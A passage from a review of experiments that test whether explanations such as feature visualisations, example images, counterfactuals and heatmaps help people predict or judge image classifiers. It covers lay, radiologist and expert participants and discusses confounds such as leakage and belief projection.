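*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could predict the response of a single unit inside InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images that activated the unit strongly and others that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were feature visualisations in some trials and real photographs in others, though the researchers had intended the photographs only as a baseline.

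The 10 people in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with feature visualisations. Without reference images they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. In a later online repetition, 260 people scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images.

The exemplar model suggests why people may find it easier to compare a new photograph with reference photographs than with synthetic images. If each mismatched feature halves similarity, a reference photograph that differs from the new one in two features has a similarity of 0.25, while a synthetic image that differs in six has a similarity below 0.02. A synthetic image of swirling fur and eyes shares no scene or lighting with any photograph, so the viewer has to work out what it depicts before looking for the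 same thing in a real picture.

These high scores may overstate what people understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) argues that people can solve this kind of trial by grouping pictures by subject. In its example, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, which is enough to pick the right photograph even though it is hard to say what the unit does detect. The paper proposes a control that replaces the strongly activating images with pictures that carry almost no information about the feature. People would score 50% on this control if the task measured only understanding of the feature.

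### Which part of the photograph matters

Photographs also don't show which of their features activates the unit. Dog eyes usually appear in dog faces, so a unit activated by a row of dog photographs could be responding to either. Supporters of feature visualisation believe that synthetic images can distinguish the two, because the program that makes them keeps only what activates the unit.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering 16% of the picture. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. This task is a form of counterfactual simulation, but it concerns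 one unit's activation rather than the classifier's output.

Each of the five groups had 50 people from Mechanical Turk, and the test covered 18 units. Two experts also answered every question in every condition.

| Reference images | Lay participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
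| None | 60% | 62% |

Among the lay participants, only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others, so feature visualisations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Blurred photographs also helped no more than the other reference images. They are the closest thing in this experiment to a heatmap, since they show where the important part is.

Even the 7-point gain is small compared with what people could achieve with simple strategies. Someone who always chose the copy with the main object least covered would score about 63% without knowing anything about the unit. Some of the gain may also come from practice, because the groups with reference images had to repeat their practice trials until they got them all right, while the group without reference images did not.

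The experts were the first two authors, who had designed the experiment. Their scores make it unlikely that the lay participants did poorly through carelessness or confusion about the task, but they are weak evidence about experts in general. Both experts also saw the same pairs of pictures five times, starting with the condition without references, so repetition may have raised their later scores.

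Why did photographs lose the advantage they had in the earlier experiment? The two copies are the same photograph, so they resemble any reference picture about equally. Suppose one copy hides a dog's head and the other hides some grass, and the reference picture shows both. In the exemplar formula, everything the copies share cancels out, and the ratio of their similarities to the reference is

$$\frac{s_{\text{head visible}}}{s_{\text{head hidden}}} = e^{\,c\,(w_{\text{head}} - w_{\text{grass}})}.$$

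Here $w_{\text{head}}$ and $w_{\text{grass}}$ are the viewer's attention weights, and $c$ is the same constant as before. A viewer who gives the head and the grass equal weight gets a ratio of 1 and has to guess. Reference images can help only by changing the weights. The results give no evidence that feature visualisations did this better than photographs, although feature visualisations should have been good at it.

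Accuracy varied widely between units. People were at or just above chance for most units but did well for a few, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Better synthetic images may help too. Fel reports that in a test with 174 people, a newer method called MACO led to significantly better predictions than the method Zimmermann and colleagues had used. That test covered only units in the output layer, each of which stands for a label, so people may have recognised the object in the synthetic image.

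### Which attributes a classifier uses

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, compared a plain display of images with two kinds of explanation for a whole classifier. They invented two animals made of blocks: Peeky, whose legs point inwards, and Stretchy, whose legs point outwards. In pictures where the position of the legs was ambiguous, the animal's colour gave a clue, because Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also varied with the animal, but the background and the animal's posture did not.

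Because a program drew the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the classifier. Changing the legs switched its output in 42% of cases, changing the colour in 7% and changing the blocks' shape in 4%. Changing the background switched it in nearly 3% of cases, but in no consistent direction.

Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. One group saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. A second group saw concepts, shown as rows of pictures with a region highlighted. A third saw counterfactuals, which show how a picture would have to change for the classifier's score to change.

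The counterfactuals came from the classifier itself, which the researchers had built so that it could run backwards. It turns a picture $x$ into a list of features $z = \varphi(x)$ and computes the score $w^{\mathsf T}z + b$. To raise the score, a program adds a multiple of the weights $w$ to the features and turns the result back into a picture:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad \Delta y = \alpha\, w^{\mathsf T} w.$$

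The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $\Delta y$ is the resulting change in the score. For example, if the weights are 2 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the score rises by 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5. Repeated steps produce a strip of pictures in which a Peeky gradually becomes a Stretchy.

The researchers excluded 48 of the 240 people who completed the study because their written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding. The table shows how many of the remaining 192 judged each attribute correctly.

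| Attribute | Correct answer | Plain grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Shape of blocks | Relevant | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Average | | 81% | 85% | 32% |

The averages for the grid and the counterfactuals did not differ significantly. The same kind of grid had scored 73% in an earlier round with 43 people, so the grid's score differed more between rounds than it did from the counterfactuals' score. On individual features, however, the counterfactuals were significantly better at revealing the role of the legs and the colour, and significantly worse on the background. The counterfactual strips contained a faint change in the background, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned noticing it concluded that the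 background mattered.

Colour was hard to find in the grid because it only tended to differ between Peekies and Stretchies. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture, so they ruled colour out when they saw blue animals of both kinds. Most people who reasoned this way failed to identify colour as relevant, whichever display they had seen. In the strips, each animal's colour changed along with its legs, so people didn't have to spot a tendency across dozens of different animals.

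The people who saw concepts did much worse than guessing. Four in five rated the background as relevant, and two in three rated the colour as irrelevant. A highlight over the whole animal can't show whether its colour, shape or posture matters, since all three occupy the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues chose the attributes partly to create this difficulty. The five concepts were only weakly related to the classifier's score, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.34, so the result is stronger evidence about these concepts than about concept explanations in general.

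Identifying the relevant attributes is also different from predicting the output. The classifier labelled 96.7% of test pictures correctly, so a person who didn't know that colour mattered and named the animal by its legs would predict nearly all of its outputs. Colour would matter for predicting the few pictures with ambiguous legs, but no participant was asked to predict those.

### What label the classifier will give

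*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 149 people predicted a classifier's output. The classifier labelled photographs as about baseball or not, and most of those not about baseball showed other sports. For each of 60 photographs, participants first said whether they thought it was about baseball, then predicted the classifier's answer, and then were told that answer.

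In the first 20 trials, everyone saw only the photograph. After that, one group also saw its four nearest neighbours, the photographs most similar to it according to the features the classifier used. In the last 20 trials, this group predicted 14.3 outputs correctly on average, compared with 12.8 for people who saw only the photograph. The difference was highly significant and corresponds to a utility score of 1.12.

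The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each block, so anyone who named every sport correctly and always expected the classifier to agree would have scored 14. People scored just above 14 when they saw neighbours. Without neighbours they scored below 14, because they too often expected errors on photographs the classifier got right.

People could see the neighbours, which were chosen using the classifier's own features, while they made their predictions. This allowed a form of leakage: if the classifier mistook a cricket match for baseball, the neighbours might well show baseball, and a participant could predict that mistake by copying them. People predicted more accurately when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's answer. The experiment had no final test without neighbours, so it can't show whether people had learned anything they could apply to a photograph on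 its own.

There are some signs that participants had worked out general rules about the classifier. One successful participant decided that the field and the uniforms influenced the classifier more than bats and gloves did, a rule short enough for people to use. People who were shown similar images also commented more on the classifier and less on the individual photograph.

Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at saying whether the photograph was about baseball. Their accuracy fell from about 99% to about 93%, while the other group's stayed at 98%. Glasgow and colleagues had deliberately chosen many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other category. If people judge a photograph by its resemblance to examples, four misleading examples next to it will sometimes sway them, even on an easy question.

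### Whether the label is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people the classifier's output and asked whether it was correct. Unlike the other tasks, this one requires no knowledge of the classifier. A dog breeder could answer every question about dogs correctly without knowing how the classifier works. Being able to predict the classifier's output would not help participants, because they could already see it.

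The study asked 320 laypeople to judge labels given by the classifier ResNet-34. About half of the people judged labels for ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the other half judged labels for photographs of dogs. A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes on adversarial images, which are altered very slightly to fool the network. Everyone saw the network's confidence and, before each question, a definition of the label and three random photographs from that category.

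| Additional explanation | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The neighbours were the training photographs with the same label that were closest to the new photograph, as measured by the network's features. On ImageNet, people who saw the neighbours did significantly better than people who saw Grad-CAM or the heatmap made without the classifier. On dogs, they did significantly worse than people with no additional explanation. None of the groups judging dogs reached 67%, the score a person would have got by rejecting every label, since two-thirds of the labels were wrong.

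Both results make sense if people compare the photograph with its neighbours and accept the label when they look alike. When the network labels a bee-eater "lorikeet", the neighbours show birds with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so people can see the mistake. When it mistakes one breed of dog for another, the neighbours may look almost identical to the dog. The harm occurred mainly on adversarial images. When the researchers left these out and weighted the other photographs by how often each type occurs, people with neighbours did best on dogs, at 82.9%. Accepting labels above a cut-off in the network's confidence alone gave 81.1%.

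Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. With 30 answers per person, this gap could be due to chance. The researchers scored close to laypeople, as we might expect on a task that depends more on recognising what is in an image than on understanding networks.

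### Photographs unlike any of the examples

Similar images can stand in for an explanation of features as long as the new photograph resembles them. The viewer doesn't have to know which of the shared features matters, because they all occur together. When they come apart, the exemplar model can go badly wrong. Suppose someone remembers one example of category A, at a distance $d_A$ from the new photograph, and one of category B, at a distance $d_B$. The formula then reduces to

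$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(d_B - d_A)}}.$$

The distances affect the probability only through their difference. With $c = 2$, a photograph at distances of 0.2 and 0.7 from the two examples gets a probability of 0.73 for category A, and so does one at distances of 3.2 and 3.7, which resembles neither example. In the second case, the prediction may rest on a chance resemblance that has no bearing on the classifier's output.

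Suppose the husky network gets a photograph of a cat on snow. Someone who has learned that the network labels snowy scenes "wolf" can predict its output, but someone who only remembers example photographs of wolves and huskies may try to judge which animal the cat looks more like. If this account is right, people who studied photographs should predict about as well as people who studied heatmaps when the test shows more huskies and wolves, but worse when it shows cats.

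None of the five studies included such a test. In the two studies of single units, the researchers chose both the reference and test photographs by how strongly they activated the unit. Sixt and colleagues didn't ask about new pictures. In the other two studies, a program picked examples that resembled the photograph in question.

*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) describes an experiment in which 48 people saw the images that most strongly activated a feature of InceptionV1. From a new set, they then had to choose another image that would activate the feature strongly and the one that would activate it least. People had difficulty picking the least activating image after seeing only the most activating ones.

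### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers now often study features that they extract with a sparse autoencoder instead of studying a network's individual units, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild the internal response $h$ of the main network from a long list of feature activations $z$, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises

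$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt response. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding it. The second penalises the total activation, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Researchers usually interpret such a feature by looking at the images, or parts of images, that activate it most. Two recent papers show how this can mislead them.

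A feature can be most active in a place that has nothing to do with its cause. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied features of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. In one picture, a feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor. They traced the activation back to the input with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation and found that it came from spilled pills. The feature responded only when pills and a frowning face appeared together, which a person would not have learned by looking at the most active patch.

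The patches where a feature is most active may not be the ones that drive its activation, because the layers of a transformer mix information from all over the picture. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found that this mismatch was rare in the early layers but affected about 14% of those inspected in layer 22. As a check, they started with a blank image and added patches of the original one by one. The activation returned faster when they began with the patches that the tracing had ranked highest than when they began with the most active patches.

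The other problem is the one with dog eyes and dog faces, that several properties occur together in all the top images. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, give the example of a feature whose top images show birds with pale tail feathers. It might respond to the colour, to the tail's position or to the fact that the bird is flying. Their method changes the strength of the feature and has an image generator redraw the picture. If $h$ is the response to one patch, $z_k$ the activation of feature $k$, and $w_k$ the direction in which that feature moves the response, the changed response is

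$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting $\gamma$ to 2 doubles it. Strengthening the feature in this example turned the tail whiter, which suggests that the colour is what matters.

To compare this with other kinds of evidence, they had a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predict which of two new images would activate a feature more. The images in each pair were similar overall but activated the feature by very different amounts. The table gives the results for features of DINOv3, a recent vision network. Guessing would score 50%.

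| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and redrawn images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top images and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The largest gain in accuracy came from adding images that activated the feature only weakly, which takes much less work than redrawing pictures. Presumably, the weakly activating birds share many of the properties that had made the top images ambiguous. Adding redrawn images raised accuracy slightly further on birds but lowered it on ImageNet. Redrawn images are also an imperfect guide, because changing a feature in a patch moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64% of the time. A language model made all these predictions, so people may not benefit in the same way.

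*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) reports a study with only 16 people and two features. Participants looked at images that activated a feature, described what the images had in common, and predicted how strongly the feature would respond to parts of other images. Their predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.51 for one feature and 0.63 for the other. A language model that read captions of the image parts reached correlations of 0.66 and 0.88.

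Most participants had correctly identified the features as "branches" and "water" but still found the activations difficult to predict. Six of the 20 test images did not activate the feature at all, and only seven people recognised all or nearly all of these. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

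## Radiologists and other people who know the images

Most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of the images, and experts might get more out of an explanation. When a heatmap marks a grey patch on an X-ray, a radiologist may recognise it as a blood vessel or the edge of a lung. But expertise could also make a classifier harder to predict. Yang and colleagues found that people who knew two categories well were less likely to foresee that a network would confuse the two.

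### Predicting a network that looks for collapsed lungs

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, ran one of the few experiments in which medical experts had to predict a network's output. Seven of the eight participants were radiology residents, with three years' experience on average, and the eighth was a medical student. The network, AlbuNet, looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. For each of eight X-rays, participants went through the same steps:

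1. They rated how likely they thought a collapsed lung was, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. They studied four other X-rays: one on which the network had correctly found a collapsed lung, one it had correctly cleared, one false alarm and one miss. Each came with the true diagnosis, the network's diagnosis and a heatmap.
3. They saw the network's heatmap for the original X-ray.
4. They predicted the network's diagnosis on a similar scale, and then learned whether they were right.

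Bayesian Teaching, the method that picks examples for a simulated learner, chose the four X-rays in the second step.

On average, participants predicted 6 of the 8 diagnoses correctly, and everyone scored between 5 and 7. The network was right on four of the X-rays and wrong on the other four. A perfect diagnostician who expected the network to give the same diagnoses as they did would score 4, matching all its correct outputs and none of its errors. Less skilled people who did the same would also average 4, provided their mistakes were unrelated to the network's. The eight participants made about 48 correct predictions out of 64, and guessing would give about 32, so luck isn't a plausible explanation for the higher score either.

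Shared mistakes could explain it, though. Someone who agreed with the network on all four correct outputs, missed the same faint collapse and raised the same false alarm would score 6 just by copying their own diagnoses. The participants did find these X-rays hard, rating a collapse only about 21 points more likely when there was one than when there wasn't.

Folke and colleagues dealt with this by holding each participant's own diagnosis constant in a statistical model. Participants' predictions still depended on what the network had output. If $d$ is a participant's own rating of an X-ray, the model implies that the prediction was higher by about

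$$12.5 + 0.37\,d$$

points when the network had diagnosed a collapse than when it hadn't. For an undecided participant, with $d = 50$, that is a difference of 31 points. So the participants weren't only copying themselves.

The researchers also infer that people started from their own diagnosis when the network was right but not when it was wrong. The evidence for this is weak, because their model groups the X-rays by the network's output, not by whether that output was right, and allowing the groups to differ barely improved the fit.

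### Reading the diagnosis off the heatmap

The researchers conclude that the explanations worked, but all eight participants saw explanations before predicting, so we don't know how they would have scored without them. Hase and Bansal had measured baseline accuracy first for this reason.

Leakage is the more serious problem. AlbuNet estimates, for every pixel, the probability that it belongs to a collapsed region. The original version diagnoses a collapsed lung if more than $b_2$ pixels have a probability above $b_1$. The heatmap that participants saw in the third step showed these same probabilities, from black for 0 to white for 1. If $b_1$ were 0.5 and $b_2$ were 1,000, a viewer who saw 3,000 bright pixels could tell that the network's diagnosis was a collapsed lung without looking at the X-ray.

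The experiment used a version with softer cut-offs, but it worked from the same map. It calculated the probability of a collapse as

$$P = \max_j \left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1 x_{j1} - b_1)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_2 x_{j2} - b_2)}}\right],$$

where $x_{j1}$ is the probability at pixel $j$ and $x_{j2}$ is a measure that rises with the number of suspicious pixels. Both fractions have to be high, so the map needs pixels that are bright and numerous.

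The simulated learner that guided the choice of examples was given the map and had to learn only four numbers, $w_1$, $b_1$, $w_2$ and $b_2$. The examples were therefore good for teaching how large and bright a patch must be before the network reports a collapse. They were much less useful for teaching how the network produces the patch from an X-ray, which a radiologist would have to know to predict the network's output on a new X-ray.

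In two further rounds, participants saw the network's diagnosis and decided whether they would certify it for images like the one in front of them. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases where it was right (72%) and 25 of 64 where it was wrong (39%). Adding the four examples to the heatmap made no reliable difference. Most decisions depended on whether the participant agreed with the diagnosis, which takes knowledge of lungs but not of the network.

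A few participants refused to certify a correct diagnosis because they thought the network did badly on a certain type of case, such as lungs that had undergone surgery. This is a rule about a feature that radiologists can see, so it could help them foresee errors on new X-rays, but nobody tested whether it was true.

### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Radiologists differ from laypeople in many ways besides what they know about X-rays. Ford and Keane (2022) avoided this problem in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* by showing the same people familiar and unfamiliar images. Their 96 participants, all native English speakers, judged a network's labels for handwritten digits. Half were ordinary digits from the MNIST collection, and half were numerals from Kannada-MNIST, written in a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka.

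Participants first saw a typical image of each numeral with its name. They then rated the network's labels from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). Each image appeared next to the three training images that had most influenced its label. Of the 21 images in each set, the network had labelled 12 correctly and 9 wrongly.

| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that people accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
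| Wrong labels that people rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Average time on correct labels | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Average time on wrong labels | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The percentages appear to leave out neutral ratings. If so, people who gave a wrong Kannada label a rating other than neutral accepted it more often than they rejected it. They spent no longer on these labels than on wrong labels for ordinary digits, so they don't seem to have noticed they were having trouble.

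Knowing the images helps people recognise an error. A practised reader can tell whether a digit is still a 2 when a stroke curls too far. But participants could see the network's label, so they didn't have to predict it. Knowing the images could make people worse at predicting errors because of belief projection, the tendency to assume that the network will label an image as they would.

Everyone in the experiment saw the three similar images, so without a comparison group it can't show whether the images helped. Ford and Keane nevertheless conclude that these examples helped people judge correct labels in the unfamiliar script but didn't help with errors. An earlier study by Kenny and colleagues did include a group that saw no examples, though it used only ordinary digits. In that study, the examples made people regard the network's errors as less wrong.

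People's own ratings are no better as evidence, because they rated the examples most helpful for correct labels on ordinary digits, and nearly everyone could judge those labels without help.

### Choosing examples to suit what a person knows

If what people need depends on what they already know, a teaching program should show different examples to different people. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that does this. The program finds a set of concepts in the network's internal responses and represents each user by a list of numbers $\omega$, one for each concept. A 1 means that the user applies the concept as the network does, and a 0 means that the user ignores it. To estimate these numbers, the program has the user label some pictures, then adjusts $\omega$ until a copy of the network, with each concept weakened according to $\omega$, gives the same labels as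 the user.

This copy serves as a simulated user. The program looks for training pictures with a large value of

$$g_\omega(y \mid x) - g_\omega(y \mid x, e).$$

The first term is the probability that the simulated user gives to the network's label $y$ for picture $x$. The second is the same probability after the program has dimmed everything except the parts that the heatmap $e$ marks. Suppose the simulated user gives "rhinoceros auklet", a seabird, a probability of 0.6 for the whole photograph but only 0.2 when just the head is visible. The difference of 0.4 suggests that the network recognises the bird by its head and the user doesn't, so the user could learn from this picture. Rong and colleagues chose this measure because people learn most from mistakes they were confident about, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect.

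One simulation involved red and orange cylinders and cubes. A simulated learner that used only colour predicted the network's behaviour better after training on examples chosen for such a learner than on examples chosen for one that used only shape.

The experiment with people tested much less of the idea. The researchers did not measure what each of the 100 participants knew. Instead, they had everyone study four kinds of auklet, or four kinds of German road sign, sorted into only two groups. This was meant to make people start out confusing the same kinds as one preset simulated user. Half the participants then saw 20 pictures chosen for this user by I-CEE, and the other half saw 20 chosen by a version of Bayesian Teaching. All participants got heatmaps. They then predicted the network's label for 15 new pictures and could look back at the examples.

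On the road signs, Rong and colleagues report that I-CEE improved accuracy by 11.5% (p = 0.007). But the network labelled 99% of these signs correctly, so predicting its output was almost the same task as recognising the sign. They also say that the Bayesian Teaching examples showed the important features of only two of the four kinds of sign. People who had seen better examples of all four would do better even if the examples weren't tailored to them.

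The bird images were a better test because the network had mislabelled 6 of the 15. Both groups had about the same overall accuracy. On the six mislabelled images, the I-CEE group scored 46.3% and the other group 40.3%, but the researchers report no significance test for this difference. If overall accuracy was equal, the I-CEE group must have scored about 4 points lower on the nine images the network labelled correctly.

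Neither result shows that tailoring helps. Every participant in the I-CEE group got examples meant for the same preset user. No group got examples meant for somebody else, although some simulated learners had, and no group went without explanations. The comments do reveal a weakness of the heatmaps. On the road signs, they always marked a circle covering the whole sign, which did not show how the network distinguished one sign from another.

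### What radiologists see in a marked region

Experts could overcome this weakness if they recognised what a heatmap had marked. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, asked 36 radiologists, with an average of 11.5 years' experience, to describe the marked regions on lung scans in the terms they would use in a report. Ten of the 20 scans showed cancer. The network had misread five of the 20, reporting cancer in three healthy patients and missing it in two who had it.

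The radiologists described 41 regions and agreed on the basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only 5 of them (12%). That figure seems to count only regions where agreement was complete or nearly so, and average agreement was higher. On benign scans, it was 72% when the network had read the scan correctly and 66% when it had misread it. On cancers, it was 70% for correctly read scans and 50% for misread ones. Neither difference was significant, which is unsurprising with so few misread scans.

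If a third of radiologists identify a marked spot differently from the rest, they will form different ideas of what the network responds to. A radiologist who thinks the network has misclassified a vessel as a tumour will expect false alarms near other vessels, while one who sees a nodule there won't.

The descriptions also gave radiologists little reason to overrule the false alarms. Most of them labelled the marked spots on these three scans as nodules, and they used words associated with cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than on the benign scans the network had read correctly. Perhaps the spots did look suspicious, and the radiologists and the network made the same mistake for the same reason. But the radiologists already knew the network's decision, which may have influenced their wording. They also saw only one slice of each scan. Radiologists normally look through many, and a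 vessel that continues from one slice to the next is easy to tell from a nodule.

### How experts explain images to each other

Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) argue in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning* that heatmaps are the wrong format because experts never use them with each other. Medical journals and bird guides print arrows with captions instead. In interviews, experts also described which features of a region mattered. A birdwatcher identifying a Bell's vireo pointed to its broken eye ring and to legs thicker than a warbler's, and named the species most likely to be confused with it.

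Pazzani and colleagues first asked 21 expert birdwatchers to rate annotated photographs on a seven-point scale. Labelled arrows got a median of 7 for emphasising the right parts of the bird, and Grad-CAM heatmaps got 3. The median ratings for whether they would recommend the explanation were 6.5 for arrows and 2 for heatmaps. These ratings only measure preferences, so they don't show whether anyone learns more from arrows.

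In a second experiment, 336 students who were not expert birdwatchers learned to tell apart three pairs of similar species, such as Western and Clark's grebes. After each guess, one group saw the correct answer with labelled arrows, another saw it with a heatmap, and a third saw the answer alone. The researchers counted how many photographs each student needed before getting 9 out of 10 right. Students who saw arrows needed significantly fewer photographs for every pair, while those who saw heatmaps did no better than those who saw the answer alone.

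The researchers drew these heatmaps by hand to mark the same features as the arrows, so the heatmaps can't have failed because they marked the wrong place. This is some of the best evidence that people need to know what to look for as well as where to look, although it concerns bird species rather than a network's outputs. The evidence would be stronger if another group had seen unlabelled arrows, because an arrow also marks a small feature more precisely than a patch of colour does.

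Pazzani and colleagues also propose that explanations should be indistinguishable from those of human experts. That goal is reasonable for teaching people about birds but risky for teaching them about a network, as one of the paper's examples shows. The researchers trained two networks on the same photographs, with different random starting weights. Birdwatchers use two marks to identify the species, but each network had learned only one of them. Pazzani and colleagues would show users both marks, because most users care more about the bird than about the network.

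Someone trying to predict one of the networks would do worse if shown both marks. If a new photograph showed only the mark that the network did not use, this person would expect the network to recognise the bird, and it might well fail. Labelled arrows could still be a good format if the labels described what the network used rather than what an expert would have used.

### Clinical studies mostly measure diagnosis

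Studies of explanations in medicine usually test whether doctors diagnose better with them. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces. The geneticists diagnosed each photograph before and after seeing the network's output. Thirteen geneticists saw the output with heatmaps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth, and the other 18 saw only the output.

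| Change in diagnostic accuracy after seeing the output | Output alone | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Network wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| All photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |

The explanations brought no significant gain. In both groups, accuracy rose when the network was right and fell by about as much when it was wrong, as happens when people follow a network without being able to tell when it errs. Overall accuracy still rose because the network's outputs were right twice as often as they were wrong.

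The explanations may have made the geneticists who saw them a little more discerning. Their confidence rose more than the other group's when the network was right and fell more when it was wrong, but the differences were small and the groups were too small to be sure. In one case the network misclassified Kabuki syndrome as another condition, to which it gave a probability of 89.5%, while the heatmap marked the eyebrows, which can be characteristic of Kabuki syndrome. An expert who knew this could have noticed the mismatch, but the group with heatmaps did worse on that photograph than the group without them.

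Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, came closer to testing prediction. They showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take the images. The researchers wanted a weak network for the study, and this one was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Participants saw the network's heatmaps first and its diagnosis afterwards. In between, the researchers asked participants for their own diagnosis, though they could have asked them to predict the network's. The feedback generally improved participants' accuracy, but not when the network was wrong, and not when students looked at X-rays that showed an injury or disease. Trust in the network fell during the study.

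Later work has found the same pattern. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. Even with the best type, a box around the finding plus a written report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

Reviews suggest that research on medical imaging AI generally does not test whether explanations help people predict the AI's behaviour. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* lists understandability, trust, decision-making, actionability and preference as the outcomes it looked for, but not the ability to predict the AI. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies, of which 15 did not mention explanations and only 2 showed any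 to clinical staff. None checked whether the staff understood them.

If hospital staff could predict which patients a network would get wrong, they would know when to double-check its output. Networks often do worse at a new hospital, partly because they have learned features of the training hospital's images instead of signs of disease, and their wrong outputs can look as confident as their correct ones. According to *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), no earlier study had tested whether explanations detect such errors better than the network's own confidence does.

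### How few studies recruit experts

Only six of the 68 heatmap studies in Müller's review (8.8%) recruited experts in the subject of the images. At least 61.8% recruited laypeople, and another 16.2% gave no information about their participants, who were probably laypeople too. Heatmaps usually failed to help such experts classify images from their field, whether medical images or sonar pictures of mines. In one study, heatmaps helped doctors when a disease was present but led them to see disease in healthy patients.

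A single study, by Famiglini and colleagues in 2024, examined whether the level of expertise makes a difference. Radiologists looked for bone fractures using several kinds of heatmap. The more experienced ones did better with finely detailed maps than with ones that marked broad areas. The level of detail made no difference to the less experienced, but they did better with an ordinary heatmap than with one that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present or absent. Müller suggests that experts may be better at working out what a problem is from its exact location. Here too, the radiologists were diagnosing patients rather than predicting a network's behaviour.

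Researchers could test how expertise affects prediction by showing the same X-rays to radiologists and laypeople and giving half of each group explanations to study. Everyone would then predict the network's output on new X-rays, half of which the network had misread, without seeing heatmaps. If experts can supply what a heatmap leaves out, explanations should help the radiologists more. If people's tendency to project their own beliefs onto the network matters more, radiologists without explanations should predict fewer of its errors than laypeople do.

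## Engineers and auditors looking for hidden faults

Radiologists know what an X-ray shows but often know little about how a network processes it. Engineers know that networks pick up misleading features, and many have used heatmaps, but they may know no more about lungs or dog breeds than anyone else. When people predicted the responses of single units, those who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. Experiments with whole classifiers also give engineers little reason to rely on heatmaps, although the experiment that came closest to testing prediction was very small.

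### Choosing the better of two networks

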